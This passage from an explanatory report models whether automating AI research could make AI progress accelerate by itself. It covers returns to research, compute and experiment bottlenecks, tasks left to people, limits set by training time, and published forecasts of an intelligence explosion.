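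The value of *λ* in this calculation is suspiciously high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists expect it to be no more than twice as fast. One possible reason is that some of the gains attributed to researchers came from more compute. When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, their growth rates determine only the ratio of *λ* to *β*, so the ratio is more trustworthy than either value alone. Lowering *λ* to 1 while keeping the ratio, *r*, at 1.39 makes *β* 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82 per cent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17.

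The starting pace is also uncertain. Other researchers estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or doubles every 7.6 months. With that starting pace and the lower value of *λ*, progress becomes ten times as fast after a little more than three years. These changes delay the tenfold pace, but if *r* is below 1, progress never reaches it. The conclusion therefore depends much more on whether *r* is above or below 1 than on the starting pace or *λ*.

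The calculation also assumes that *r* stays the same through all nine doublings, although *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limits. It leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments and any tasks that AI can't do.

### What present AI systems add

All of these estimates of acceleration apply to a laboratory that AI already runs by itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback loop is strong enough today, when AI does only part of the work. They multiply three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the result is greater than 1:

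*return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms*

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined score on many AI tests whose steady rise was described earlier.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It is much like *r*, but research effort here includes the compute for experiments and for running AI researchers, as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. They assume that research effort also triples, because the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. This gives a return to research of 1.

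They estimate the gain from better algorithms by comparing models' index scores with the compute used to train them. Scores rise by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises scores as much as doubling training compute, since either lets a company train a model that would otherwise have needed twice as many chips.

The remaining number is the effect of a more capable model on research effort. Nobody has measured it properly, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. With a return of 1 and a gain of 6.5, it must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. It would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent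 more productive.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. At this threshold, each point raises research effort by about 15 per cent, so 4.5 points roughly double it. When the return to research is 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes the same time only if research effort doubles. AI progress therefore sustains its own pace only if doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the effort that goes into improving it.

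To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet along with its coding agent, Claude Code. Nobody had then shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive, and an experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If AI contributed nothing at the start and now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated for Mythos Preview, productivity rose by about 9 per cent a point (the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09). To reach the threshold, it would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points.

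Nine per cent is probably too high. Anthropic thinks its staff overestimated the effect, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be about 2 to 4 per cent a point. Total research effort also rises proportionally less than people's productivity, because it includes experiments as well as labour. The calculation also combines figures from different models, taking the fourfold gain from Mythos Preview and the 16 points from another model. Two of the paper's authors call the whole calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" in their note for METR.

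### What would change the verdict

The result is most sensitive to how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table shows how the threshold changes if research effort still triples each year.

| Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | Growth each year | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 months | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
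| 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | 1.7 | 9% |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the doubling time from Chan and colleagues' calculation, used in the middle row, the staff's own estimate of their productivity would put AI research almost exactly at the threshold, and tenfold growth would put it past the threshold. A more realistic gain in productivity, such as twofold, would still fall well short in every row. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If efficiency hasn't grown faster to match, the return to research has fallen and the threshold is higher.

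The gain per point could also have risen recently, even though it averages 9 per cent. If AI had made researchers 1.5 times as productive by the tenth of the 16 points and four times as productive by the sixteenth, the average would be the same, but each of the last six points would have added about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. Nobody has published measurements that would show whether this has happened. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

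They also suggest a way to estimate the gain without asking researchers how productive they feel. Older data on how far extra computing at run time can make up for a weaker model imply that one index point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running them. If a company divides its budget sensibly and spends a tenth of it on AI researchers, having 30 per cent more of them raises research effort by only about 3 per cent.

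On these figures, if the gain is 15 per cent a point, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers. At the lower end of the range, even the whole budget wouldn't quite be enough. No company has published this share. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, OpenAI's hundredfold increase must have started from 1 per cent of its research compute or less. After the increase, the share could be anywhere from small to nearly all of that compute.

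### How both results can be right

An estimate of *r* above 1 can be consistent with the finding that progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, because the two describe different situations. The estimates of *r* assume that AI does all the research, so doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the amount of research labour. The calibration describes laboratories in 2026, where a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by about 48 per cent, or 0.56 of a doubling, if each index point adds 9 per cent. In each case, the strength of the feedback loop is the increase in research effort, measured in doublings, multiplied by the return to research. Progress accelerates by itself only if the result is greater than 1.

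| | Research in 2026 | Fully automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of research effort for each doubling of efficiency | 0.56 at most | 1 |
| Return to research effort | 1 | 1.39 |
| Strength of the feedback loop | 0.56 at most | 1.39 |

The researchers treat the results in the two columns as compatible. Parker Whitfill is an author of both the estimates in the right-hand column and the calibration in the left-hand one. Chan and colleagues rely on his estimates for their tenfold pace, and they also accept that AI's contribution to research hasn't yet reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

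The columns still differ in the return to research, and more automation can't resolve that difference. If the return is exactly 1, even a fully automated laboratory would only keep progress at a constant exponential rate. If it is slightly lower, progress would gradually slow after full automation. If it is 1.39, progress would begin to accelerate before full automation, once a doubling of efficiency raised research effort by about 65 per cent. That threshold is somewhat above the 48 per cent implied by the staff's estimate and far above the roughly 20 per cent implied by a twofold gain in productivity.

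## Whether compute, data or unautomated tasks would hold progress back

In the earlier ten-task example, people still did a tenth of the work, so the project could run at most ten times as fast. That limit assumes that a laboratory can't substitute one input for another, but often it can. A team can make up for having few chips by thinking harder about which experiment to run, or use many chips to try every idea and keep whatever works.

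The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. If researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible uses *σ* per cent more compute for each researcher. Economists often combine the two inputs in a formula that keeps *σ* constant:

*R = [γK<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

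Here *R* is total research effort, *K* is the compute for experiments, *L* is research labour (human or artificial), and *γ* (gamma) is the weight on compute. If *σ* equals 1, the formula becomes *K<sup>γ</sup>L<sup>1−γ</sup>*.

Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight. At *σ* = 0.5 the formula simplifies to 2 ÷ (1/*K* + 1/*L*). If compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit, 1/*L* approaches zero and research effort at most doubles. At *σ* = 2 the formula becomes (½√*K* + ½√*L*)², which grows without limit as labour grows. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when only labour increases.

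| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips and AI systems that can do all its research labour. If *σ* is above 1, compute eventually stops mattering, and explosive growth requires only that *r*, the returns to research effort, exceeds 1. If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *γ*). Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute's weight, *γ*, is therefore two-thirds, *r* would have to exceed 3, well above the central estimates for AI software. If *σ* is below 1, explosive growth requires ideas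 to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because even a fixed team of people would then produce an explosion.

They define explosive growth as growth that runs to infinity, but a temporary burst could still be large. Suppose *σ* is 0.8 and unlimited AI labour suddenly raises a laboratory's research effort sixteenfold. If *λ*, which reflects how well researchers work in parallel, is 0.75, progress starts at eight times its old pace. If *β*, which reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5, progress then slows by 29 per cent with each doubling of efficiency and returns to its old pace after six doublings. If one doubling used to take a year, those six would take a little over two years.

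### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *σ* from 27 yearly observations, between 2014 and 2024, of headcount, wages, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Over this period, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. This shift implies a different *σ* depending on whether the formula combines researchers with compute or with experiments.

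If the input used alongside labor is compute, it became much cheaper relative to wages. Its share of spending could rise only if companies increased the amount they used by more than the price fell, as they would with a good substitute for labor. This version gives an elasticity of substitution (*σ*) of 2.58, so a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the company's largest model, and those models were growing quickly. If chips become ten times cheaper while the largest training run becomes a hundred times bigger, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much. Whitfill and Wu find that the price of such experiments rose faster than wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting more expensive evidently can't do without it. This version gives a *σ* of −0.10. The model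 doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate mentioned earlier, that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went into experiments, implies a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true one had stayed constant. If it changed a lot, Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the version based on experiments could be badly wrong, because it treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant. The more optimistic version is also fragile, since its estimate fell from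 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices in another way. They describe this result as similar, but it falls below 1, the threshold that separates the two versions' conclusions.

A laboratory could avoid huge experiments if small ones predicted their results. If trials at a thousandth of full size were reliable, it could run a thousand times as many. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but Chan and colleagues caution that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem by themselves. Whitfill and Wu point out that such algorithms improve experiments and full-sized training runs in the same proportion, so the laboratory could still run only as many full-sized experiments as before. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small trials.

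Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needs experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues describe one that would measure *σ* directly. A company would randomly assign its research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Because this is expensive, they suggest replacing human labour with AI labour, or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

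Doubling labour would be a poor test, however. With equal weights, it raises research effort by 33 per cent if *σ* is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if *σ* is 2, a difference too small to expect managers to judge. Ten times the labour would make the difference clearer, raising effort 1.8-fold in the first case and 4.3-fold in the second. A company can run ten times as many agents for a month far more easily than it can hire ten times as many people. But present agents soon run out of improvements they can find, so a small gain might reflect weak agents rather than scarce compute.

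### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Training compute could be a bottleneck even if experiments required none. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest standard at predicting text, and about one twenty-ninth to reach a stricter standard. Its advantage therefore grew with the size of the training run. By contrast, a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers, seemed to help equally at every size.

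Most of the efficiency gains that researchers could trace depend on scale. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), the traceable gains raised efficiency 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, with scale-dependent changes contributing a factor of 2,700. The remaining improvements amount to a factor of only 2.6 in eleven years, or about 9 per cent a year.

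If future improvements follow the same pattern, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might get little from the algorithms its AI researchers discover. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the equation

*C = min(A, T) × T*

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. As long as *A* is smaller than *T*, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once *A* passes *T*, further improvements do nothing until the company gets more chips.

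They also offer a reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. Companies expected to have far more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for ways to get more out of small training runs. Nor could they have tested algorithms that needed much more compute than they had. A company with a fixed supply of chips would search differently, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

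This reply is plausible, but it doesn't show how many improvements such a search would find. Academic laboratories have had small budgets for years, yet the scale-independent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found were modest. Past algorithmic progress therefore probably overstates what a laboratory could achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

### Weak links in research

Economists call the reasoning behind the ten-task example the weak-links argument, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Tadepalli notes that it led the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones to emphasise full automation as the condition for explosive growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti developed the argument in a 2026 paper. According to the summary by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, each addition to a large stock of AI workers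 raises output by less than the one before, so the growth they cause trails off.

Tadepalli gives a formula for the limit. If *L* is the number of human researchers and *h* is the share of tasks that only people can do, then unlimited AI labour can raise research effort to at most

*L ÷ h<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>*

In this formula, *σ* measures how easily one research task replaces another. If people must do a tenth of the tasks, the limit is ten times when *σ* is 0. It rises to a hundred times when *σ* is 0.5, because the laboratory can partly make up for scarce human work by doing more of the automated tasks. People can also move from automated tasks to the ones that remain. The tasks left to people therefore restrict progress less than the simplest arithmetic suggests, though they still impose a limit as long as *h* stays the same.

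Judgement about which questions and experiments are worthwhile is an obvious candidate for a weak link, because agents are much worse at it than at coding. A laboratory with poor judgement can test more ideas and keep the ones that work, but this uses up experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the reverse, in which researchers save compute by designing and choosing experiments more carefully. Good judgement would therefore get the most out of a fixed supply of chips. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested would have wasted much of that supply, because they dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial data.

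The amount of checking, by contrast, grows with output. If agents run a hundred times as many experiments and a person has to examine every result, checking will soon take up far more than a tenth of the work. A laboratory can limit this by having automatic tests and other AI systems reject most results before a person sees them. This filtering works less well for claims that a training method will succeed at full size than for code, because a wrong answer may look convincing until the company has paid for the full run.

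### If the human share keeps shrinking

The weak-links limit rises every time machines take over another task. At a *σ* of 0.5, halving the share of tasks that only people can do quadruples the limit. If that share fell from a tenth to a twentieth and then to a fortieth, the limit would rise from 100 times to 400 times and then to 1,600 times. People would still be necessary, but they would hold progress back less and less. How quickly machines take over the remaining tasks may therefore matter more than whether any remain.

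Davidson and colleagues make this argument for the whole economy. In their simplest model, automating 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth. That model sets *σ* to 1, which rules out bottlenecks by assumption, so the figure is of little use for judging an economy that has them. They agree that bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still be explosive if the automation of new tasks is fast enough to offset them. Chan and colleagues accept the argument in principle, but note that nobody has data on which tasks in AI research will stay hard to automate.

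Tadepalli tries to measure whether automation is fast enough. Standard models of AI research treat a poor researcher as a fraction of a good one. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much work each unit of inference compute does on those tasks.

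Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the laboratory has more and more AI researchers but still has to wait for people to do the work AI can't. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it. The number of AI researchers stays fixed, and a fixed workforce can't sustain the pace of progress as ideas get harder to find.

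Each kind of improvement has its own version of *r*. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the capability return is the same measure for the weak-links limit. Progress accelerates by itself only if both returns are above 1, and the lower one determines how strongly it accelerates.

Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient, which together imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of better hardware. The other half goes to three estimates based on training, including the slow scale-independent gains from Gundlach and colleagues' work. Staff numbers at leading AI laboratories have grown almost as fast, by about 2.4-fold a year. These growth rates give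 an efficiency return of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The capability return comes from METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days after 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to more compute. The model assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. The lengths of METR's tasks then imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. This gives a capability return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

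Because all these figures are uncertain, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (self-sustaining acceleration) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli cautions that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreement among published estimates and the data are historical.

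The finding that efficiency is the weaker return deserves some doubt, because the capability estimate depends on ranking tasks by how long they take people. Machines have rarely taken over work in the order of any such ranking, and a researcher can choose a question in ten minutes that no AI system would have chosen. METR's tasks are also better defined than much of research. The estimate of how work is spread across longer tasks uses only 15 tasks of more than four hours. When Tadepalli included all tasks over one hour, the share of remaining work automated by each doubling fell from about 60 to 30 per cent. That change alone would lower the capability return from 3.45 to about 1.4, much closer to the efficiency return.

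The model also leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks, so even the favourable half of the simulations assumes that laboratories never run short of chips for experiments. Another omission could make the model underestimate progress. An AI system that chose research directions better than any person might transform the whole laboratory's work, but the model would count it only as more efficient at that task.

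### Where more data can come from

AI companies have relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of this text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. People can also write demonstrations for a model to imitate, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a model that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, companies have partly avoided both limits by using *synthetic data*, which AI systems generate themselves. An example is a model's own successful attempts at problems whose solutions a computer can check.

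This also works for the parts of AI research where a computer can quickly measure success, such as making training code faster. In biology, a model can propose a million molecules in an afternoon, but someone still has to test them in cells, animals or patients, which is slow and costly and often gives unclear results. A shortage of data may therefore slow AI systems' improvement at AI research less than it slows the spread of that improvement to other fields.

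Data could still slow the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, many apparent gains in algorithms came from better training data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering poor text out of internet data probably gives a one-time boost, while AI systems could help create new problems for models to solve in later rounds of training. They also cite research by Anson Ho and others, which found that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data. If that continues, a fixed supply of text would be less of a constraint.

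Both views leave open what happens with abilities that are hard to score, such as research judgement. Training data for such abilities will accumulate slowly, however many agents the laboratory runs, until researchers find a quick way to tell whether a research direction is worthwhile.

### The slower loop through revenue

The number of chips need not stay fixed, because AI companies can spend their growing revenue on more of them. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, close to the 3.3-fold growth in the world's stock of AI chips. But outside investment has so far funded most of the companies' spending, so their ability to buy more chips depends on what investors expect as well as on what customers pay.

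This loop changes the effect of a compute bottleneck. In the production function at the start, doubling both labour and compute doubles research effort. If AI labour is already abundant and *σ* is below 1, research effort eventually grows at the same rate as compute. A chip shortage would then tie progress to the growth of the chip supply without stopping it. But if researchers need experiments close to full size, extra chips help only if companies don't put them all into larger training runs. A company that triples both its research compute and its largest run can run no more full-sized experiments than before.

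This loop is much slower than the software loop because it requires construction, and companies also need permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Spending on AI also can't grow faster than the economy indefinitely unless AI makes the economy grow faster.

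Davidson and colleagues model that possibility. In their account, economic growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI systems ultimately returns more than a dollar of output, which companies can reinvest in more computing. Hardware research is especially important because it has suffered much less from diminishing returns than research in other sectors. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

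If the feedback is only just strong enough for output to become infinite in the equations, reaching that point may take many decades. In one illustrative calculation, full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere lead to it within six years. That calculation assumes that no essential task or input holds progress back.

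## How fast an explosion could run and when it would stop

In a growth equation with a finite-time singularity, capability becomes infinite on a specific date, so the equation must fail before then. It can still describe years of real progress well, just as exponential growth describes bacteria until they run short of food. The speed and size of an explosion therefore depend on what stops the growth first. Toby Ord's August 2026 paper for Forethought shows that infinite growth is harder to produce than the usual equations imply, because AI improves in steps and each step takes time.

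### Accelerating growth with and without a singularity

Suppose that an AI system's capability, *A*, determines how fast it improves:

*dA/dt = f(A)*

If the speed is proportional to capability, so that *f(A)* = *A*, growth is exponential. If the speed rises with the square of capability, each doubling takes half as long as the last, which produces a singularity, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord points to growth between these two, such as *f(A)* = *A* log *A*. Its doublings keep getting shorter, so growth is faster than exponential, but they don't shrink quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The table starts each equation at *A* = 2 and sets the first doubling at twelve months.

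| Speed of improvement | First four doublings (months) | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 1,000 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | 1,000 years |
| A log A | 12, 7, 5, 3.9 | 3.5 years | 10 years |
| A² | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | just under 2 years | just under 2 years |

To find out whether an equation has a singularity, Ord adds up the time needed for every small gain. A gain of *dA* takes *dA* ÷ *f(A)*, so the time from the starting level, *A<sub>0</sub>*, to infinity is

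*T = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A<sub>0</sub> to infinity*

As long as *f(A)* stays above zero, a finite total means capability becomes infinite on that date. If the total grows without limit, capability keeps rising but is finite on every date.

The usual equation for automated research can't produce the growth in the middle row of the table, because it raises *A* to a fixed power, and any power above 1, even 1.001, produces a singularity. Ord thinks *A* log *A* is plausible if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another's work. He concedes that this is a narrow case, since duplicated effort or rising difficulty could easily disrupt it. If AI improved continuously, this kind of growth would matter little.

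### Why generation time matters

In practice, AI improves one generation at a time. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the first four multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, capability is 1,024 times higher, and the pace has risen from one doubling in the first three months to four in the last three. But even if the gains grew far faster, capability would still be finite on every date, because only four generations fit into a year and each multiplies capability by a finite number.

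Suppose instead that each generation only doubles capability but takes half as long as the one before: 3 months, 1.5 months, 0.75 months and so on. However many generations there are, they take less than six months in total, so capability passes any given level within that time. The tenth generation takes about four hours and brings capability to 1,024 times its starting level. The twentieth takes about fifteen seconds.

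Ord proves that growth in steps has a singularity only if the generation times shrink fast enough that their total is finite and the gains add up without limit. The size of each gain hardly affects whether there is a singularity. In one of his examples, the first generation adds 1 to capability, the second adds a half, the third a third and so on, while generation times shrink only slightly faster than those fractions. Capability does reach infinity, but if the first generation takes three months, this takes about 25 years, and the first billion generations add only about 21. An equation with a singularity can therefore describe much slower progress for decades than an equation without one.

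Early measurements of an explosion would be hard to interpret for the same reason. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, growth would be faster than exponential but would not necessarily lead to a singularity. Ord also argues that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from returns measured over a limited period, because later returns may be better or worse. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and later training by trial and error.

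### What sets the generation time now

Chan and colleagues consider training runs, which can take three months or more, the most significant of the slow processes in AI research. In their calculation of a tenfold pace, software efficiency starts out doubling every 4.5 months. At twelve times that initial rate, it would double about every eleven days. If a laboratory could improve its software only by training a new model every three months, each model would have to be 256 times as efficient as the last to keep up.

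A laboratory can improve an existing model with further training or better tools, and put the improved version to work within weeks or days, without training a new one from scratch. More efficient training would also let the laboratory reach a given level of capability in a shorter run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

A laboratory must also divide gains in training efficiency between shorter training runs and better models. If a new method doubles efficiency, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can train an equally good model in half the time, or use twice as much effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) in the same time. Suppose capability in the example of shrinking generations means effective compute. Training efficiency must then quadruple with every generation to double capability in half the time. By the tenth generation,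 the algorithms would have to be about 260,000 times as efficient as those of the first.

Tom Davidson's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates how retraining would affect the pace of AI progress. He assumes that research is fully automated and that progress would accelerate if new models needed no training time. His theoretical analysis implies that retraining would slow the acceleration somewhat but not prevent it, since training runs can become shorter as software improves.

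His spreadsheet model gives a longer delay than the theoretical analysis, because that analysis assumes that training runs have already become very short by the time the spreadsheet begins. If the first run in the spreadsheet lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months in all unless he chooses very extreme values. If the first run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and more than seven months in all.

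Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months to a tenfold pace includes no delay for retraining. Multiplying it by Davidson's factors would give roughly three to four years. This crudely combines two different models, but it suggests that training time could stretch an explosion from months to years, even if returns to research stayed high.

### What would end the acceleration

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but a better main training run takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The software tools are only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so improvements from rewriting them would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

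Suppose that, in the example of shrinking generations, none can take less than a month. The first two take 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one takes a month. After a year, capability is about 500 times higher, compared with 16 times if every generation had taken three months. From the third generation on, however, capability grows exponentially at a constant rate, three times the rate at the start.

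Ord describes an explosion of this kind in phases. Human researchers first produce steady exponential growth. AI then shortens the generations, and growth accelerates until the generations can't get any shorter. Growth then becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and could continue long after the acceleration ends. Finally, improvements start to run out and capability levels off.

Capability could level off at very different heights. Ord lists several limits that could stop an explosion short of the perfect reasoner that people sometimes assume it would produce. The best possible neural network might be far worse than some other design running on the same chips. The available data might lack information that a system needs to learn certain skills, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that the need for better-than-human data would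 slow an explosion but not stop it. Weaknesses in the first system could also stop its successors from getting very far, so two explosions that began with different systems might end at different levels.

Acceleration could also come and go. The "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues expect have two causes. One is a low ceiling on the part of the process that AI improves, as with chip code that already runs at half its possible efficiency. The other is that AI may be good at improving one necessary part of the process and poor at improving another. If the compute costs of the two parts add up, overall efficiency, *A*, is given by

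*1/A = 1/A<sub>1</sub> + 1/A<sub>2</sub>*

where *A<sub>1</sub>* and *A<sub>2</sub>* are the efficiencies of the parts. Suppose each part uses half of the compute and AI improves only the second. Making that part ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and no further improvement to it can bring the factor above 2. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in the second part raised overall efficiency by half a per cent. After the tenfold improvement, it adds less than a tenth of a per cent.

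A spurt of this kind stalls until AI learns to improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new kinds of network. A laboratory's software for running models could therefore start improving much faster while its model designs improved at their usual pace.

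### How much progress an explosion could compress

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden account for both the speed of an explosion and its limits in one estimate. They give an explosion about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. A year of progress means the recent yearly gain from better software and more compute combined, but in the explosion all of it must come from software.

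Fitting three years of AI progress into one without more compute would require software to progress nearly seven times as fast as it has recently. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, for a combined gain of at least twelvefold a year. Over three years, that comes to more than 1,700-fold, which software alone would have to match in one year.

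Davidson and Houlden's percentages come from simulations with three uncertain inputs. They assume that deploying AI that can fully automate research speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32. They let *r*, the returns to research effort, start between 0.4 and 3.6 and fall as software approaches its limits. They place those limits between a millionfold and a ten-quadrillionfold (10^16) improvement over the starting point.

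The limits are the weakest part of the estimate. To set them, Davidson and Houlden interviewed people about how, and by how much, efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, then had others review the answers. In a later exchange with a reader, one of the two called these figures especially speculative. He also accepted as fair the criticism that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulations allow, which would make very dramatic explosions more probable. The simulations show what follows from informed guesses rather than from observed cases, because no laboratory has achieved such an acceleration.

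### Forecasts

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the *Takeoff Forecast* with its scenario *AI 2027*. Its median estimate was that superintelligence would arrive about a year after the first superhuman AI programmer, with a wide margin of error. The scenario put that programmer in March 2027. The estimate depends heavily on the group's judgement of how much each more capable system would speed up research, so it isn't independent evidence that the speed-ups would be that large.

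A pilot study published by METR in August 2025 asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. These forecasts predate most of the rapid growth in the use of coding agents in 2026, so the same people might answer differently today.

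In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system "powerful enough that it could autonomously build its own successor". His forecast is about automating AI development, which would not necessarily make it faster. Clark knows more than most forecasters about how AI companies work, but his company has a commercial interest in the outcome.

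The most recent of these forecasts is in a September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, including Clark. They cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they say that people should take full automation within the next few years seriously. The extrapolations rely on METR's 50 per cent time horizons. If the horizon was 16 hours in the spring of 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach about nine months of working time by mid-2028, but only about five weeks if it goes back to doubling every seven months.

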